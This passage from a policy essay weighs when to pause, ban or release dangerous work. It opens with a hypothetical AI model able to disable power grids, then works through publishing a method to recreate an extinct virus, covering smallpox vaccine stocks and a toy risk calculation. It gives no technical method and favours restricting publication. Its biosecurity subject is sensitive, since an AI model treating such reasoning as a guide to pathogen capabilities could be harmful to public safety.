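If a rival published an equivalent model in the third month, continuing the pause would do much less good. The company would need to estimate how many more attackers its own release would help. If tests instead showed that the model could shut down power across several countries for months, the possible loss would be much larger, and the company would need to consider a ban.

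### Example: a method for recreating an extinct virus

Suppose a laboratory wants to publish a complete method for recreating a contagious virus that no longer exists in nature. Supervised researchers could use the method without publication, so limited access is possible here too. An epidemic might kill millions of people but would probably leave others able to respond, so the second step doesn't settle the question.

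The defences against smallpox give some idea of what is available. In its 2019 report, WHO estimated that the world had 600 to 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine. That is far too few for everyone, but WHO's advisers recommended vaccinating mainly people who had been in contact with patients or were caring for them. WHO's *Smallpox* explains that patients become infectious only once they have a fever, which makes it easier to find their contacts in time.

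The defence might therefore work well against one outbreak that doctors in a rich country recognised quickly. It would be less reliable against several outbreaks at once. Lowry reports that manufacturers couldn't produce enough countermeasures for a large outbreak, and Inglesby warns that a few countries hold most of the vaccine. WHO's committee found that countries had failed to share countermeasures fairly in the global mpox outbreak.

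Publication would bring little benefit if researchers could study a safer relative instead. Suppose it is worth 1 unit now and 5 later, and there is a 1% chance that somebody uses the method to cause 100,000 units of damage. If the defence costs 10 units, release is better than a reliable pause only if r is above 0.999, and better than a ban only if r is above 0.994. Nobody could test a vaccination plan well enough to justify such a precise claim about r.

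Reviewers would also learn little from a pause, because everyone already knows that the virus is dangerous. The procedure therefore favours a ban on publishing the method or using it outside a few supervised laboratories. Work on vaccines, drugs and tests could continue, as it does under the BWC. Reviewers might replace the ban with a pause if broad protection was already in place and the method offered a large medical benefit that no safer virus could provide.

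The decision to withhold a paper should also depend on what other scientists have already published. If most of the method is public, withholding one more paper might achieve little, and governments could do more good by screening DNA orders and sharing vaccine stocks. But if the paper supplies the one step that others have failed to solve, withholding it could prevent most of the danger.
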